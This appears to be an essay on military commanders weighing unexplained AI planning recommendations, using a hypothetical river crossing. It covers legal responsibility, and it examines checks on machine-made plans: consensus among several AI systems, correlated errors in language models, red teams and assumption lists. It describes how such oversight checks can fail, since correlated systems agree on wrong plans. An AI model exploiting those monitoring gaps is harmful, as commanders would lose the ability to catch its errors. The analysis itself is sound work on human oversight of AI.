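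If the southern plan has the hidden fault, it succeeds 10 percent of the time and otherwise ends in disaster, so its expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 500 = −440.

| Plan | Chance of hidden fault | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0% | 60% | 40 |
| South | 0% | 75% | 62.5 |
| South | 2% | 74% | 52 |
| South | 5% | 72% | 37 |
| South | 10% | 69% | 12 |

If the chance of a hidden fault is 5 percent, the southern plan is the worse choice, even though it is still much more likely to succeed. The two plans are equally good when that chance is about 4.5 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, the army would need about 67 comparable trials without such a fault to be reasonably sure that the chance was below 4.5 percent.

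The staff's plan can have hidden faults too. A 5 percent chance that unseen artillery would cause the same kind of disaster at the northern crossing would lower the plan's expected value from 40 to 16, well below the southern plan's 37. The staff's reasons therefore matter only if they make a hidden fault less likely. They probably do for mud, but not for artillery that nobody on the staff suspects.

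Two other effects could make the real success rate lower than 75 percent. A program that scores thousands of plans and recommends the highest tends to pick one whose score is too high by luck, so its predicted success rate is likely to be an overestimate. The simulation also assumes that every unit carries out the plan as written, so the real success rate will be lower if company commanders adapt badly because nobody could tell them the reason for the plan.

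### What the law requires of the commander

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts duties of precaution and proportionality.

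None of these rules requires a commander to understand how a computer reached its recommendation. But suppose the southern plan requires shelling a village beside the marsh. To judge proportionality, the commander needs an estimate of how many civilians the shelling would harm and some idea of the advantage it would bring. A 75 percent chance of success provides neither. If the designers didn't penalize civilian deaths, the policy may have chosen the site without accounting for the village.

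Courts judge such decisions by what the commander could reasonably have known. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander would probably meet that standard by relying on a well-tested system and checking what the staff could check, but would fail it by approving the shelling without asking whether anyone lived in the village.

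*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, says there are no clear guidelines on how much of a system a reasonable commander has to understand, and that the conflicts in Ukraine and Gaza are already testing commitments that commanders will understand the systems they use.

Criminal law may also leave no one liable for an attack based on a faulty recommendation. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely trusted the recommendation might not have known this. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a planning program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The commander's own army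 could still punish negligence, and the state would remain responsible for violations by its forces.

Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors remain responsible for using MRI scanners they can't fully explain. Wood similarly thinks it is reasonable to hold a handler responsible for what a military dog does. But the doctor and the handler have had training with the scanner or the dog and have some idea of when it goes wrong. An army that gives a commander an untested planner and no such training should share the blame.

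### When accepting makes sense

A commander has the most reason to accept an unexplained recommendation when errors would do little harm or the system has a long record at the same task, and the most reason to reject it when the decision is irreversible and a mistake would hurt people outside the army.

| Decision | Time to decide | Can the commander reverse it? | Cost of a mistake | Ease of checking | Stronger case |
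|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where drones search first | Minutes | Yes | Lost time | Easy, from what they find | Accept |
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds | No | The ship's crew or, if it is an airliner, its passengers | Almost impossible in time | Accept only after extensive trials that include airliners |
| Shelling a building in a town | Minutes to hours | No | Civilian lives | Often possible | Refuse until someone verifies the target |
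| Crossing a river before dawn | A few hours | Hardly | Hundreds of soldiers | Partly possible | Refuse unless the staff can rule out the worst faults |
| An offensive next month | Weeks | Until it starts | Thousands of soldiers | Possible | Keep the plan and test it |

Lack of time makes an explanation less useful, but it also removes the chance to catch a mistake. A commander in a hurry therefore has to rely on earlier trials of the system. If there were none, a short deadline is not a reason to accept the recommendation.

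The quality of the alternative also matters. If the staff's best plan had a 10 percent chance of success instead of 60, and staying put meant losing the brigade, the commander should probably take the unexplained plan even with a substantial risk of a hidden fault. Grant may have been in a similar position, with his campaign stalled.

A commander can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. The brigade could prepare for the northern crossing while a few engineers test the southern bank and a drone looks for guns in the north. If the southern bank can hold a tank and the drone finds the guns, crossing in the south is reasonable. If the brigade can't check either before dawn, crossing in the north is probably better, because the staff knows much more about how ordinary crossings go wrong than about how this system fails. Going south could still be justified if the system had a good record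 on soft ground in cases where it disagreed with the staff.

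## What checks could stand in for an explanation?

Artillery units calculate the aim twice, separately, and fire only if the two answers match within a set tolerance. Hill and Blair propose a similar check for machine-made plans. Several AI systems, built independently and perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would work on the same problem, and their answers would have to pass two "gates." At the first, calibration by consensus, a plan earns trust if the systems reach similar answers. At the second, calibration by disagreement, a human looks for the bias or bad data behind any conflicting answers.

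Hill and Blair model the second gate on the way artillery adjusts its fire. The crew expects the first shells to miss and uses the size of the miss to correct its aim. But an artillery observer can see both the target and where the shell landed. If one system recommends the southern crossing and the other the northern, the staff has no known correct answer to compare them with. Plans also have no set tolerance, so if both systems choose the south but one plan starts at two in the morning and the other at four, somebody has to decide whether they agree.

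### When two systems are wrong together

Suppose the brigade has two systems, and each picks the wrong site 10 percent of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems always err on the same occasions. With two error rates of 10 percent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. There are only two sites, so two wrong systems always agree.

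| Correlation of errors | Both right | Systems disagree | Both wrong | Share of agreed choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 86.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If the systems' errors are independent, acting only when they agree cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors more than triples that remaining rate. The staff wouldn't notice this from daily use. Correlated systems disagree less often, so humans would be called on less often and the arrangement would seem to be working better.

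### Programs that failed on the same tests

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a vote among them would be far more reliable than any one of them. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs for the same simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

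Twenty-three of the programs were right in more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. Two contractors who have never met could both leave mud out of their simulators, because good soil data is hard to get and nobody asked for it.

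Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs shared mistakes even when they were written in different programming languages or by different companies' AI.

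Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement seems to come from outvoting one bad program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times.

Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

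Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce the errors they share. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

Adding more models also helps less than one might expect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent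 of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

These percentages come from exam questions, so they don't carry over to a river crossing. But they do mean that anyone who claims two planners fail independently should have to prove it, which is hard to do by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. The brigade has a similar problem on a smaller scale. By the 3/*n* rule, an army would need about 300 comparable trials without a joint failure to be reasonably sure that both planners fail together in less than 1 percent of crossings. It would need just as many to show that a single planner was that reliable.

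One test for shared errors requires no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. A staff could test two machine planners with "the southern site is safer" and "the northern site is safer." The test would miss the error if both planners consistently preferred the wrong site.

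A better approach is to make the systems differ on purpose. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out how parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance. An army could pair a learned policy with a rule-based planner such as CADET, and give each a simulator and terrain data from a different source. But both would probably still get the same intelligence report about the enemy's guns.

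### Would agreement have let Grant's plan through?

Hill and Blair want their gates to admit brilliant but baffling plans, such as Grant's march on Vicksburg. But consensus among several systems favors plans that all of them would produce.

A second system's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. The system in the earlier example disagreed with the staff 19 times and was right in ten of those cases, or 53 percent. If a second system judged the same 19 recommendations and endorsed nine of the ten good ones but only one of the nine bad ones, 90 percent of the recommendations it endorsed would be right. If it instead endorsed half of the good ones, because the rest were too unusual for it, and half of the bad ones, because it shared some of the first system's faults, the figure would still be 53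 percent.

A good plan that only one system finds would go to a human. In the river example, it would go to the staff, who already think the southern site is the worse one.

Researchers disagree about how strongly AI systems converge on familiar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that example and argues that the original work set too low a standard of comparison. Neither paper tested military planners. An army could test them by counting how often a second planner comes up with the surprising plans that did well in exercises.

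Disagreement between systems is most useful when there is a safe way to stop. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew landed using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The brigade has no comparably safe fallback, because its usual choice, crossing in the north, isn't safe if enemy guns cover the site.

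### A red team and a few hours

Instead of a second program, the staff could use a red team, a group of people who try to defeat a plan they didn't write. Unlike the intelligence officer in an ordinary wargame, a red team can come from outside the staff and has less reason to want the plan to work. An engineer on the team might notice the mud, and the team might also think of an enemy move that the simulator never tried, such as letting the first tank company cross and then destroying the bridge behind it.

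Playing two turns at each site would take three to four hours at the pace the Army's staff guide allows, and that could be most of the night. The red team could also miss the artillery, because it has the same intelligence as everyone else.

The staff could instead ask the red team to place the enemy's forces so that the southern plan becomes the better one. The red team would probably put guns within range of the northern site in the first few minutes, and the staff would then know where to send its drone. This would give the staff a claim to check, though it wouldn't reveal why the policy chose the south. If the red team couldn't find a believable enemy position that favored the south, the staff would have some reason to suspect the simulator.

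Software can red-team a plan much faster than people can. Vidra and colleagues tested an arrangement in which five AI agents propose plans, other agents attack each one, and an adjudicator revises the best two. But their doctrinal score gives credit for sustainment and balanced forces, so Grant's plan would have lost points for leaving his supply lines.

### Warnings about unfamiliar ground

A program can also compare the current situation with its training data and warn the staff when they differ greatly, as Druce and colleagues' Amidar display did. The comparison takes seconds once engineers have chosen how large a difference should trigger a warning. It might catch a new enemy weapon or a river much wider than any in training, but it wouldn't catch a familiar-looking crossing that the simulator had always got wrong, or marsh that the network treats as road.

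False alarms are another problem, because every real battle differs in some way from a simulated one. Suppose 20 of 100 crossings are unfamiliar, and a warning goes off for 16 of them and for 16 of the other 80. It catches most of the unfamiliar crossings, but half of its alarms are false, and officers might soon ignore it.

A printed list of what the training covered would be cruder but might work better here. It would give the range of river widths and the types of enemy weapon and ground. An engineer who saw that the list had no entry for soil would understand the problem in about a minute, regardless of how the network represented the marsh.

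### What would make the plan void

The staff already lists the assumptions behind its own plans. For a machine's plan, it would have to reconstruct them, and it could do much of this by changing one input at a time and rerunning the simulation. If the southern plan's predicted success falls from 74 to 40 percent when enemy tanks start closer to the farm track, their starting position belongs on the list. If making the ground softer changes nothing, or the simulator has no setting for soft ground, the staff has learned that the simulation doesn't account for mud.

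The list might look like this:

| The plan assumes that | Sign that this is false | Check until | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marsh can carry tanks | Engineers' probes sink too far | Midnight | Cross in the north |
| Enemy guns cover the northern site | A drone finds no guns in range | 1 a.m. | Cross in the north |
| Enemy tanks need two hours to reach the farm track | The tanks start moving early | The last company is across | Shell the track and send anti-tank teams |

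The deadlines matter because it is too late to change sites once the first company has entered the marsh. With access to the simulator, a staff could probably write such a list in about an hour, though checking the marsh and the guns would take longer. The list will miss any assumption that nobody thinks to vary, and any that fails only in combination with another. It is still probably the most useful of these checks for the effort involved, because it gives patrols and drone crews something specific to look for.

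### Judging the staff and the machine together

The brigade can still fail even if all of these checks work, for example if nobody acts on the warning. To judge the whole arrangement of people and machines, Pfaff proposes 13 possible measures, grouped under three kinds of fit.

Representational fit concerns the picture the staff works from. The measures include whether the picture matches the ground in enough detail, whether it shows uncertainty, and whether the radio signals from collecting the data reveal where the headquarters is. A display that left out soil would score badly even if the planner was good.

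Inferential fit concerns the explanations people and machines form from that picture. To score plausibility, the staff would list competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and rate how far each one explains the evidence, leaves it unexplained or contradicts it. In the river example, one hypothesis would be that guns cover the north, and a competing one would be that the simulator is wrong about the marsh.

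Fit of output and adaptation covers the resulting decisions and what the staff learns from them. A staff that went ahead in the south after its drone found no guns in the north would score poorly on this measure. Pfaff proposes that staffs rescore all the measures in each decision cycle and track the trend.

Scoring the whole arrangement makes sense because a fault in the display can ruin a decision as easily as one in the planner. But Pfaff gives no passing scores, and people would have to judge several of the measures themselves. Hypotheses score higher on one of these, coherence, if they are compatible with existing doctrine, so it could count against an unconventional plan, as the consensus gate could. Because the results of a decision are known only afterwards, the measures are better suited to a year of exercises than to a single night's decision at a river.

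Military staffs have much more experience with some of these checks than with others. They wargame their own plans and list their own assumptions, and artillery units routinely verify firing data. Hill and Blair report no trial of their gates on plans. Pfaff's measures are also proposals, though he borrows some criteria for good decisions from Douglas Peters and colleagues, whose work drew on DARPA and Army experiments with software for commanders. Researchers have studied the Amidar warnings, After-Action Review for AI, and having people decide before they see the advice, but the experiments described earlier did not involve military staffs.

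The assumption list and the red team would be the easiest checks to try on machine-made plans because staffs already know how to use both. An exercise could include a machine planner with a planted fault, such as a failure to account for mud, and observers could record which check revealed the fault and how long before the crossing it did so.
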